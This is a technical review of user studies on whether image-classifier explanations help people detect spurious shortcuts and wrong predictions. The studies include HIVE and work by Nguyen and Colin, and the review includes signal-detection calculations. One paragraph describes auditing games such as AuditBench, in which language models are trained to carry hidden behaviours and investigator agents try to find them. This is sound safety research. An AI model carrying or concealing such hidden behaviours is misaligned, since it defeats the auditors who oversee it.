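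The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds, the lowest average error that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

1 − D_JS,

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if the sets are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The researchers report accuracy instead because their classifiers did not get close enough to this limit for the error to be a reliable estimate.

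The pictures came from two computer-generated collections, one of flat shapes such as hearts and ovals and one of coloured three-dimensional objects. The heatmaps were made with Integrated Gradients.

| | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional objects |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 57–72% |

If the classifier favours neither answer, 72% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2 and 83% to about 1.9. Both are well above zero, so the explanations did differ.

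The most surprising results are for pictures that had no spurious signal and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Their heatmaps should not reveal the defect, yet the classifier still reached 59–69% on the flat shapes and 98–100% on the three-dimensional objects. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use to recognize the network as defective. Learning a shortcut for one class had apparently changed how the network processed the other classes.

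They also criticise the earlier study's similarity measures, using artificial heatmaps of known quality. Ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 on known-signal detection, and pure noise scored 0.965. The classifier's accuracy was 82% for the ideal heatmaps and 51% for the noise, which clearly shows that the noise failed. The ideal heatmaps did not reach 100% because, by design, some pictures had the same heatmap for both kinds of network.

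The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, which says that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown signals. The classifier learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which had exactly the defect it was later tested on. It did not need to know where the signal was in any picture, but it had far more examples of the defect to learn from than an engineer with one suspicious network could have. The experiment did not test whether a classifier trained on stripes would detect a network that relied on squares. All the pictures were of simple shapes. No human participants tried the task, so the claim that people could not see the difference rests on the researchers' own inspection.

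### Developers choosing between two models

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, instead used maps designed to contain the answer. They recruited 43 people with machine learning experience and used the answers of 42. The participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One had learned from correct labels, and the other from pictures in which cars, vans and trucks were labeled "bus or train", so it actually detected smaller vehicles.

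Participants first studied 32 examples with both networks' predictions. They then answered 15 questions, most of which asked which network was more likely to be right about a new picture. One group saw no maps. The others saw SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps or artificial "oracle" maps, either with the examples only or with the questions too. The researchers drew the oracle maps by simple rules so that the difference between the two networks' highlighting always indicated the right answer.

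People without maps answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. The table gives the accuracy of the other groups.

| | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps with the examples only | 80.0% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| Maps with the questions too | 48.9% | 66.7% | 75.6% |

None of these differs significantly from 67.8% after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups had only about six people each, so the study could have missed a real benefit. The published margins of error are also about as wide as they would be if every answer were independent. One person's answers tend to be correlated, so the true uncertainty is larger. SmoothGrad's swing from 80.0% to 48.9% may mostly reflect which people happened to be in each group.

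The oracle maps gave away the answer, so participants should have scored nearly perfectly if they had known how to read them, but they scored only 75.6%. Participants also interpreted the same maps very differently. One thought a network looked for smooth lines, and another thought it looked for any coherent object.

When writing about the networks, five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned false alarms on cars or other vehicles, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with real maps. So the oracle maps helped some people describe the defect, but this didn't clearly help them decide which network to trust on a given picture.

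In another task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer. The simple, useful pattern was that blurring did not change the answer if the network had found no bus or train. Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, but only three of the 24 with real maps did. Some people with Grad-CAM maps wrote more elaborate theories, such as that the network responded to streaks of similar colour. Im and colleagues suggest that maps can draw attention away from patterns that are obvious in the predictions. The samples are small, but a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance.

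### Newer ways to look for unknown defects

One response to these results is to combine many maps into a table, so that people don't have to read them one at a time. Hinns and Martens (2025) do this in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. Their method divides each picture into named parts, such as a Chihuahua's eyes or the background, and uses the maps to calculate how much each part influenced the classifier. A viewer can then see that the background matters across hundreds of pictures without having to notice this in any one of them.

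*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) does something similar for sound. Its method collects the moments that most influenced a classifier and groups them into recurring concepts for a person to check. In tests on recordings with controlled spurious correlations, it revealed a classifier that relied on laughter to detect applause. Unlike TCAV, it doesn't require anyone to think of laughter first. But the person still has to recognise that laughter is a shortcut, and both methods inherit any false alarms in the explanations they combine. A table built from the cat and dog maps above would probably list the watermark for the non-defective networks too.

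Tests with people often reveal part of the answer to participants. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants mark concepts that an image classifier should not use. The instructions first tell them about a wolf detector that relied on snow, and for one of the two models the researchers added likely spurious concepts to the list. This tests whether people can recognise a bad reason once they see it named, which may be much easier than discovering one.

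How a display presents a model's reasons also affects people's judgement. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explain biased models. Adding explicit information about the model's output and about the size and direction of each feature's effect improved people's understanding by 0.68 standard deviations, but made them only slightly more aware of bias (0.22) and slightly less trusting (−0.26). As in the husky study, lower trust in a defective model could also reflect general suspicion. Trust changed much less than understanding, which fits the dog studies, in which people often noticed a problem without rejecting the model.

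For language models, researchers now study unknown defects through auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give an investigator some tools, and measure how much the tools help the investigator find it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and its investigators are AI agents instead of people. Some tools produced relevant evidence that the agents failed to use. The raw output of tools based on the model's internals was too long and noisy to help the agents until the researchers filtered it in several stages.

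Implanted defects make these games possible, because scoring the investigator requires knowing the right answer. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can depend heavily on how researchers implanted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether tools that help with implanted behaviours will help with natural ones. The same concerns apply to a dog classifier trained on pugs that always stand on a highway. Its shortcut is cleaner and more consistent than most that arise by accident, so it may be easier to find.

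## HIVE: telling right predictions from wrong ones by their explanations

Participants in the dog studies judged a whole classifier. Once people are using a classifier, they more often have to judge its individual answers, some of which will be wrong even if the network is sound. Explanations could help if they looked different for right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues tested this in HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), a set of 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each.

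### Heatmaps and prototypes

HIVE compares four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, and the other two use prototypes. The Grad-CAM heatmaps came from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. BagNet's heatmap shows the evidence it adds up from small patches of the picture.

The other two networks compare parts of a new photograph with prototypes, small patches of training photographs that the network has learned to treat as typical. ProtoPNet chooses the class whose prototypes match the photograph best. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether that branch's prototype is present in the photograph.

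Kim and colleagues tested all four methods on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and also tested the heatmaps on ImageNet. In nearly all the studies, they replaced the class names with labels such as "Species 45" so that workers had to use the explanation instead of what they knew about birds. The workers had little experience with machine learning. For each study, the researchers prepared ten sets of photographs and gave each to five workers.

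### One explanation at a time

In the agreement task, a worker sees a photograph, the network's prediction and the explanation for it, and says whether the prediction is correct and how confident they are. Each worker judged ten predictions, five right and five wrong. For Grad-CAM on birds, workers accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If accepting a right prediction is a hit and accepting a wrong one a false alarm, then

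d′ = z(0.724) − z(0.672) = 0.595 − 0.445 = 0.15

c = −½ (0.595 + 0.445) = −0.52.

The workers clearly leaned towards accepting predictions and hardly separated right ones from wrong ones. The gap of 5.2 percentage points is about as large as its standard error, so it is consistent with workers being unable to tell the two apart. The table repeats this calculation for the other methods with published rates for both kinds of prediction.

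| | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 | −0.39 |

Workers judged little more than half of ProtoTree's predictions correctly, which was not reliably better than guessing. No method did well on both datasets. BagNet was among the best on birds and the worst on ImageNet.

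These values of d′ come from group averages, which can make individuals look less sensitive than they are. Suppose one viewer accepts 95% of right predictions and 74% of wrong ones, and another accepts 50% and 16%. Each has a d′ of about 1.0, but their average rates of 72.5% and 45% give a d′ of only 0.72. For Grad-CAM on birds, the effect is probably small, because workers' scores varied little more than chance would produce with five photographs of each kind. The workers who judged ProtoPNet differed much more in how many wrong predictions they accepted, so the typical worker may have had a d′ somewhat above 0.53.

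One reason for the poor results is that workers did not know what "Species 45" looked like. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the heatmap studies with three example photographs of the predicted class. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, overall accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points for Grad-CAM and 7.1 for BagNet. The four d′ values rose to between 0.56 and 0.84. In all four cases, workers also became even more inclined to accept predictions, and they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Some or all of the improvement may have come from comparing the birds directly, which does not require a heatmap.

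### How different the maps of wrong predictions are

Workers can use the maps to tell right predictions from wrong ones only if the maps for the two differ. One possible difference is where the map is brightest. In the supplementary material's results for all the bird test photographs, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the bird for 92% of right predictions and 83% of wrong ones. A worker who accepted every prediction with its brightest point on the bird would have had a d′ of about 0.45, better than the workers' 0.15, but would still have accepted 83% of the network's mistakes.

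Workers do not seem to have used this clue, since their confidence was almost unrelated to how well the map located the bird. The clue would not have exposed most wrong predictions, because a network that confuses two similar species usually relies on a sensible part of the image, as the tree-bark classifier did.

The first version of HIVE, from 2021, left heatmaps out of the agreement task because a heatmap is supposed to describe faithfully what the network does, whether or not that matches a person's intuition. The later version included them. A faithful map of a reasonable mistake will look reasonable, so low scores on this task show that heatmaps are a poor basis for accepting or rejecting an answer, not that they are inaccurate.

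### Is it confirmation bias?

Workers accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method in the table. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. Workers who expect the network to be right will find something in most explanations that seems to support its prediction. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers need falsifiable explanations, which can look wrong when the prediction is wrong.

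The data fit this account, but HIVE had no group that judged predictions without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations made workers more accepting. Workers may have assumed that a computer is usually right. The melanoma trial by Xu and colleagues included such a group, and wrong advice lowered people's accuracy almost as much without a saliency map as with one. If the same is true of bird identification, workers accepted wrong predictions mostly because of the predictions themselves.

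A lean towards acceptance can also be sensible. The ResNet-50 used for birds was right about 81% of the time on ordinary test photographs. A viewer who knew this, and had a d′ of only 0.15, would make the fewest mistakes by accepting every prediction. Doing so worked badly in HIVE because Kim and colleagues had chosen photographs so that half of the predictions were wrong. The low d′ is therefore more serious than the negative criterion. Viewers can adjust their criterion after learning how often the network is wrong, but this doesn't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones when the explanations look the same.

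Workers overestimated how much they had learned from the explanations. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 on average after the task, then lowered it to 3.5 when they saw their scores. They also said they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were more accurate than the one with explanations, by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

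### Four explanations side by side

In the distinction task, a worker sees one photograph with four explanations, each for a different class, and picks the one for the correct class. For heatmaps, the worker also picks the one for the class the network predicted. The four heatmaps are for the network's four highest-scoring classes if its prediction was right, and for its top three classes and the true class if it was wrong. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

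| Grad-CAM on birds | Workers' success |
|---|---|
| Finding the correct class when the network was right | 71.2% |
| Finding the correct class when the network was wrong | 26.4% |
| Finding the network's choice when the network was wrong | 53.6% |

When the network is right, its choice and the correct species have the same map, so a worker who can recognise only the network's choice will score well on both questions. The 71.2% may therefore reflect only that ability. When the network was wrong, workers still found its choice more than half the time, but they found the correct species only about as often as they would by guessing. The maps helped people work out what the network had chosen, but were almost no help in judging whether that choice was correct.

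The way Kim and colleagues displayed the maps probably explains much of this. In the agreement task, they scaled each Grad-CAM map separately, so every map had some bright region. In the distinction task, they scaled the four maps together, which preserved differences in brightness. These differences are closely related to the class scores. ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps over all positions, and computes a class score as a weighted sum of the averages plus a constant:

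yᶜ = Σₖ wₖᶜ · (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ + bᶜ.

The Grad-CAM weight αₖᶜ is then wₖᶜ/Z, so the Grad-CAM map, before the ReLU removes negative values, sums to exactly yᶜ − bᶜ over all positions. A class with a higher score therefore usually has a brighter map. A worker could find the network's choice by picking the brightest of the four maps, without learning anything about birds. A printed list of the scores would give the same information more precisely.

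The maps would also be a poor tool for overruling the network. At the success rates in the table, someone who used them to choose the species in ordinary test photographs would be right about 63% of the time (0.81 × 71.2% + 0.19 × 26.4%), compared with 81% for someone who always accepted the network's answer.

For ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the results don't show how well workers do when the network is wrong. Workers found the correct class 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 71.2% for Grad-CAM on correct predictions.

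Showing one explanation is closer to how most people use a classifier, and it lets researchers measure both sensitivity and criterion. Showing several explanations addresses Rudin's complaint that people usually see only the map for the top class. It also removes the effect of a general tendency to accept predictions. However, it guarantees that one of the four classes shown is correct, and a real user would not know that. HIVE did not test a combination of the two, in which people see four maps and judge whether the network's prediction is right. Four maps of similar brightness might have warned people that the prediction was uncertain.

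### Objections to HIVE's design

Hiding the class names stops people from using what they already know about the classes, but it also hides information that real users have. In the 2021 version, Kim and colleagues ran the ImageNet distinction task with and without class names.

| Workers found the correct class | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 27.8% | 45.4% |
| BagNet | 42.0% | 32.0% |

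Seeing the class names helped workers with Grad-CAM, probably because they could check whether the "tripod" map highlighted a tripod, but made them less accurate with BagNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that BagNet's maps are more useful without names because a map's brightness reflects the evidence for its class. Workers who knew the names may have looked for the object instead of comparing brightness. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether people see the names, and results with hidden names may not apply to people who know the classes.

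Another problem is that Kim and colleagues had to simplify the prototype explanations. The full ProtoTree has 511 nodes, which overwhelmed people in early trials, so workers made only the last two decisions. The workers did understand decision trees, since they correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple one for classifying fruit. For ProtoPNet, the researchers removed the similarity scores and shuffled the prototypes so that the scores would not influence workers' own similarity ratings.

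Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that these changes made the test unlike the network's own procedure. ProtoPNet decides by adding up weighted similarity scores, but HIVE hid those scores and sorted the prototypes by class. They also object that people interpret fine-grained ratings differently from one another, and that the rectangles around prototypes can include parts of the picture the prototype does not depend on.

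The missing scores matter because people cannot reconstruct them by eye. Workers in HIVE followed the right procedure, choosing the species whose prototypes looked most similar to them, but the correlation between their similarity ratings and ProtoTree's own scores was only 0.06. Davoodi and colleagues found the same problem with more precise outlines and simpler questions. People accepted 95% of the prototypes from the best network, TesNet, as identifying parts of the subject, but judged that the prototype and the matching region of a new photograph showed the same thing in only 43% of cases.

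Davoodi and colleagues then showed people the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph, each with its class number and relative score, and asked which class the network had picked. People answered correctly 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and 92.9% for TesNet. These figures are much higher than HIVE's 54.5%, but the tasks differ. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision, so people could mostly find the answer by tallying the classes and scores they were shown. For ProtoPool, which spreads its decisions over many more prototypes, people were right only 48.8% of the time.

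The criticism is fair about how well people can follow a prototype network, but it does not show that the explanations help people catch mistakes. Davoodi and colleagues asked people what the network had decided and did not ask whether the decision was right. Displaying the scores mainly makes the network's choice easier to see.

The effect of the workers' lack of expertise is harder to assess. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that bird experts might judge a bird classifier differently. An ornithologist could reject the answer "elegant tern" after seeing that the network based it on the wrong feature. But an ornithologist could often name the bird from the photograph alone, so a study of experts would need a group that sees no explanations to show what the explanations add.

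### Guessing the network's wrong answer

HIVE's workers could often find the network's choice by comparing maps. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found that maps can make the choice harder to find when people see maps for only one answer. They showed crowd workers photographs with the correct labels, said that a computer had mislabeled each one, and asked them to pick the computer's label from five options, of which the other four were random ImageNet classes. Some workers also saw five saliency maps: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from a method that finds the 20%, 40% or 50% of the picture that best preserves the network's output.

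In the first experiment, workers were right 81% of the time without the maps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with different workers in each. The table shows its results by type of error, using Shen and Huang's classification.

| Likely cause of the network's error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
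|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking object | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| Part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| Another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| Background or scene | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| Wrong label in the dataset | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| All photographs | 200 | 73% | 63% |

The drops were statistically significant only for similar-looking objects, for backgrounds and for all photographs combined. The tests treated photographs as independent cases, but one group of 42 workers gave all the answers with maps and another group of 63 gave all the answers without them, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. This problem is smaller in the first experiment, where most workers saw both conditions, and its result was similar.

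The task was easy without maps because the wrong options were random. If the computer has mistaken one breed of dog for something else and only one of the five options is a dog, people can answer without a map. Maps may have drawn attention away from this clue, much as Im and colleagues suggested about their bus and train detectors. This would explain why maps lowered accuracy most for similar-looking objects, which people got right 84% of the time without maps.

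The result for backgrounds is more worrying for anyone who hopes to find spurious signals. In Shen and Huang's example, the network labelled a photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain", though it showed no curtain. People's accuracy at guessing the network's label for such photographs fell by 18 percentage points with the maps, even though a map that highlights the bathroom should help. The second experiment had only 18 such photographs, but the first found a similar drop, from 75% to 54%.

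Shen and Huang offer several possible explanations, including that the maps are inaccurate, that heatmaps are a poor format, and that the methods work badly on photographs the network gets wrong. Because workers saw all five maps together, the study cannot show whether one good map would have helped.

### Later studies with HIVE's questions

Researchers have used HIVE's questions to test their own new explanations. In *InfoDisent*, Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024) replace the last part of a trained network so that each of its channels corresponds to a prototype. In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) produce similar explanations without changing the network's predictions. They asked 60 people per dataset to judge predictions on HIVE's four-point scale.

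*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports a pilot in which 33 people each saw four kinds of explanation for bird photographs. One came from the paper's own network, IsoPartFormer, which splits the bird into parts and processes each part without access to the rest. The evidence it attributes to a part therefore comes only from that part, and it displays this evidence as a percentage of the total for all parts and pairs of parts. Two competing networks, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer, also explain their answers by parts or prototypes but let information leak between regions.

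| | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent, ImageNet | 60% | 45% | 0.39 |
| InfoDisent, birds | 81% | 57% | 0.68 |
| EPIC, ImageNet | 64% | 55% | 0.22 |
| EPIC, birds | 61% | 71% | −0.26 |
| Grad-CAM, birds (2026 pilot) | 72% | 43% | 0.76 |
| ProtoViT, birds (2026 pilot) | 65% | 56% | 0.25 |
| IsoPartFormer, birds (2026 pilot) | 66% | 59% | 0.18 |
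| PDiscoFormer, birds (2026 pilot) | 78% | 76% | 0.05 |

Borycki and colleagues emphasise that people were significantly confident in the network's correct predictions, but someone who accepted every prediction would score 100% on that measure. On birds, people who saw EPIC's explanations accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that people had trouble spotting wrong predictions, and note that earlier methods had the same problem.

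They also asked people which of two classes the network had chosen, given an explanation for each. People were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on birds, compared with 50% for guessing. *EPIC* presents this as evidence that the explanations improve understanding. Both results are statistically significant, but the improvement over guessing is small. With *InfoDisent*, the figures were 59.3% on ImageNet and 64.7% on birds.

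People did much better with Grad-CAM in the 2026 pilot than in HIVE, rejecting 57% of wrong predictions compared with 33%. In the pilot, the average of their success rates on right and wrong predictions was 64.6% (95% interval 56% to 73%). The interval rests on 99 answers and reflects differences between people but not between photographs, so the choice of photographs could account for some of the improvement. When people chose among four explanations, the earlier pattern returned, and when the network was wrong they found the true species only 20% to 32% of the time, depending on the method.

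The pilot also suggests that explanations can convey a network's choice well without doing much to expose its mistakes. In the four-way task, people's answers matched the network's choice 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer and 38.4% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did better when people had to tell right predictions from wrong ones, although the intervals overlap. Tomczyk and colleagues give an example in which IsoPartFormer mistook a common tern for an elegant tern, with more than half of the evidence coming from the appearance of its body. The explanation describes the decision accurately, but a viewer who cannot tell the two terns apart has no reason to object to it.

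## Heatmaps compared with similar examples, confidence scores and automatic metrics

Unlike HIVE, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included a group who judged predictions without an explanation. It also tested an alternative to heatmaps. The study asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a network's answers, 161 for everyday photographs from ImageNet and 159 for photographs of 120 dog breeds.

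Everyone saw the photograph, the network's answer and its confidence score, which is the probability the network gave to that answer. One group saw nothing else. Each of the others also saw one of these:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the picture that gives the class the highest score
- a map from a salient-object detector, a program that marks the most eye-catching object without any access to the network
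- the three most similar training photographs from the class the network had chosen

Two pictures count as similar here if the network's last convolutional layer responds to them in nearly the same way. Each person judged 30 photographs. The network classified a third of the whole set correctly and another third incorrectly. It also misclassified the rest, which the researchers had altered slightly to make it fail.

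| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet: people | ImageNet: correct judgements | Dogs: people | Dogs: correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 30 | 72.4% | 35 | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 31 | 72.6% | 30 | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 32 | 73.9% | 31 | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 34 | 72.1% | 32 | 61.7% |
| Similar examples | 34 | 76.1% | 31 | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar examples than with Grad-CAM or the object detector's maps. Results for the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, although the object detector's maps contained no information about the network. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either similar examples or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. They also scored about one point lower with Grad-CAM, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

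Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw similar examples were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. The groups were so small that this only suggests the result for lay people also holds for experts.

### Why explanations hurt on dog breeds

In this study, 67% of the network's answers were wrong, so someone who rejected them all would have been right more often than any of the groups that judged dogs. Anything that made people more willing to accept answers would lower their accuracy. The results for the unaltered dog photographs, half of which the network had classified correctly, suggest that the lower accuracy came mostly from people accepting more answers.

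| Dogs, unaltered photographs | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 79.0% | 67.5% | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Salient-object detector | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.46 | −0.33 |
| Similar examples | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 | −0.63 |

The differences in sensitivity are small enough that they could be due to chance. The criterion shifted more clearly, since people shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or similar examples accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect answers. This lowered their accuracy most on the altered dog photographs, where every answer was wrong. Calculated from the published averages, the rejection rates for those answers were about 68% with only the confidence score, 65% with Grad-CAM and 58% with similar examples.

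The same leniency helps when most answers are right. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often each kind occurs in the full dog dataset. People shown similar examples then did best, at 82.9%. A rule that accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.5 was right 81.1% of the time. People shown only the score, or the score and a heatmap, did worse than the rule. So whether similar examples hurt people's accuracy on dogs depends on how often the network is wrong.

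### What a map leaves out

When a classifier mislabels a dog, the heatmap usually highlights a large part of the dog's body, so it gives little reason to doubt the answer. The same is true of HIVE's heatmaps for bird species that the classifier confused.

Similar examples add information about what the chosen class looks like. In one case, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The Grad-CAM map was no help because it only highlighted the bird, but the nearest lorikeets in the training set had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. Everyone in the study saw a definition of the class and three typical training photographs before each question, so the advantage of similar examples on ImageNet probably came from having close matches to compare. Similar examples help only if the viewer can see the difference. When the network confused a Gordon setter with a mountain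 dog, the nearest examples looked almost the same as the dog in the photograph, and lay people took the resemblance as confirmation.

The confidence score carries information about the rival classes. If only two breeds matter and their class scores are S₁ and S₂, the softmax step gives the first a probability of

p₁ = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂).

With scores of 5 and 2, the probability of the first breed is 95%. With scores of 5 and 4.8, it is 55%. The heatmap for the first breed could look identical in both cases, since its score is 5 each time and most displays rescale the map. The viewer can tell from the probability that the second case was nearly a tie.

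The confidence score seemed much less useful in the study than it would be on the full dataset, because the study used a larger share of misleading scores. Nguyen and colleagues chose three equal sets of unaltered photographs. In the first, the network was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. In the second, its confidence was near the middle. In the third, the score was misleading because the network was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. People who saw only the score judged 77%, 52% and 45% of the dogs correctly in these sets. Of the dog photographs in the full dataset that fit one of the three descriptions, 74% are of the first kind and about 6% are of the third.

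### Examples with matching patches

A year later, two of the same researchers tested examples again in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), with 709 people, on ImageNet and the 200 bird species that HIVE used. This time the examples were part of the classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the 20 training photographs most similar to the new one and chooses the most common class among them, so the photographs it displays are the real basis of its answer.

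They also built two classifiers that compare photographs patch by patch. These re-rank the 50 nearest training photographs by how well their five best-matching patches agree with patches of the new photograph. The display marks the matching patches with boxes, so a viewer can check whether, for example, the beaks in the two photographs look alike. The table shows the better classifier's results on birds, with half of the answers right.

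| Birds | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 58.8% | 65.5% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Nearest examples | 96.3% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| Examples with matching patches | 86.0% | 46.6% | 69.7% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

(The 96.3% follows from the published accuracy and rejection rates.)

By d′, people shown nearest examples separated right answers from wrong ones better than people shown matching patches or no explanation. They accepted nearly all the right answers but also two-thirds of the wrong ones, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that nearest examples fool people into trusting wrong answers. Matching patches gave the best results on this test mainly because they made people stricter about accepting answers. At the accuracy the classifiers reach on ordinary bird photographs, the same acceptance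 rates would make people right about 87% of the time with nearest examples, 83% with no explanation and 81% with matching patches. Someone who most needs to catch errors might still prefer the patches.

These comparisons are rough because each group judged a different classifier, with its own mistakes and kind of confidence score. A cleaner comparison uses only the patch-based classifier. People who saw its examples without the boxes were right 65.7% of the time, four percentage points less often than those who saw the boxes, so the boxes helped.

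On ImageNet, the group without explanations did best, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for the group shown nearest examples. This reverses the 2021 result, in which everyone judged the same network. The researchers note that differences in the pictures and mistakes may explain part of the reversal.

They also tried letting the classifier decide when its confidence score was high and giving people only the remaining photographs. For the ordinary network without explanations, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 86.1% to 88.6%. On birds, where lay people had little to add, it made almost no difference.

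### Predicting what the network will do

Judging an answer requires knowing something about dogs or birds, so some researchers have asked whether maps help people predict the network's output, right or wrong. Someone who can predict the output has learned something about how the network works and may be able to judge where it will fail.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) gave 64 people with a technical background 14 photographs and asked whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each. For every photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones for which they knew the network's output. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, and half saw the network's class scores for them. Nobody saw a map or a score for the photograph they were asked about.

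People with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly and people without them 55.1%, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Class scores had no significant effect. This doesn't contradict the case for confidence scores, since a score for one photograph is weak evidence of how confident the network will be about another.

Even with maps, people predicted fewer than half of the network's errors. They expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. Someone who always answered that the network would report the animal would have been correct on ten of the 14, or 71%. The maps did change which features people thought the network used. Parts of the animal, such as legs and ears, made up 84% of the features named by people with maps and 55% of those named by people without them. People with maps mentioned backgrounds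 and colours less often, although a network may rely on these too.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found much larger benefits in some conditions. Their participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers to seven new photographs without any maps. They did this three times. The measure of usefulness was

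Utility = (accuracy after training with maps) / (accuracy after training without maps),

so a value above 1 means that the maps helped. About 240 people completed each of three tasks. In the first, the network told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used two families of leaves that people could not tell apart by shape. The third used two species of fox that a standard ImageNet network often confuses.

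| | Average accuracy without maps | Utility of Grad-CAM | Utility of the gradient map | Utility of SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 1.34 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Leaves | 75% | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Foxes | 60% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

With Grad-CAM, people predicted the husky network's answers correctly 82% of the time. This supports the original husky study, and the design is stronger because general suspicion of the network would not help anyone predict its answers. Recognising the animal would not help either, because half the answers participants saw were wrong. On leaves, the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. None of the six methods helped with foxes.

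Colin and colleagues suggest, much as Rudin did, that maps show where in an image a network responds but not what it responds to there. Snow is easy to recognise once a map highlights it. If the map highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responded to the ear's shape, colour or size, and both species have ears. To test this idea, they used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity to measure how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. There were only three tasks, so other differences between them could also explain the pattern, but it fits the results for dog breeds and birds.

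### Three ways to pick the best map

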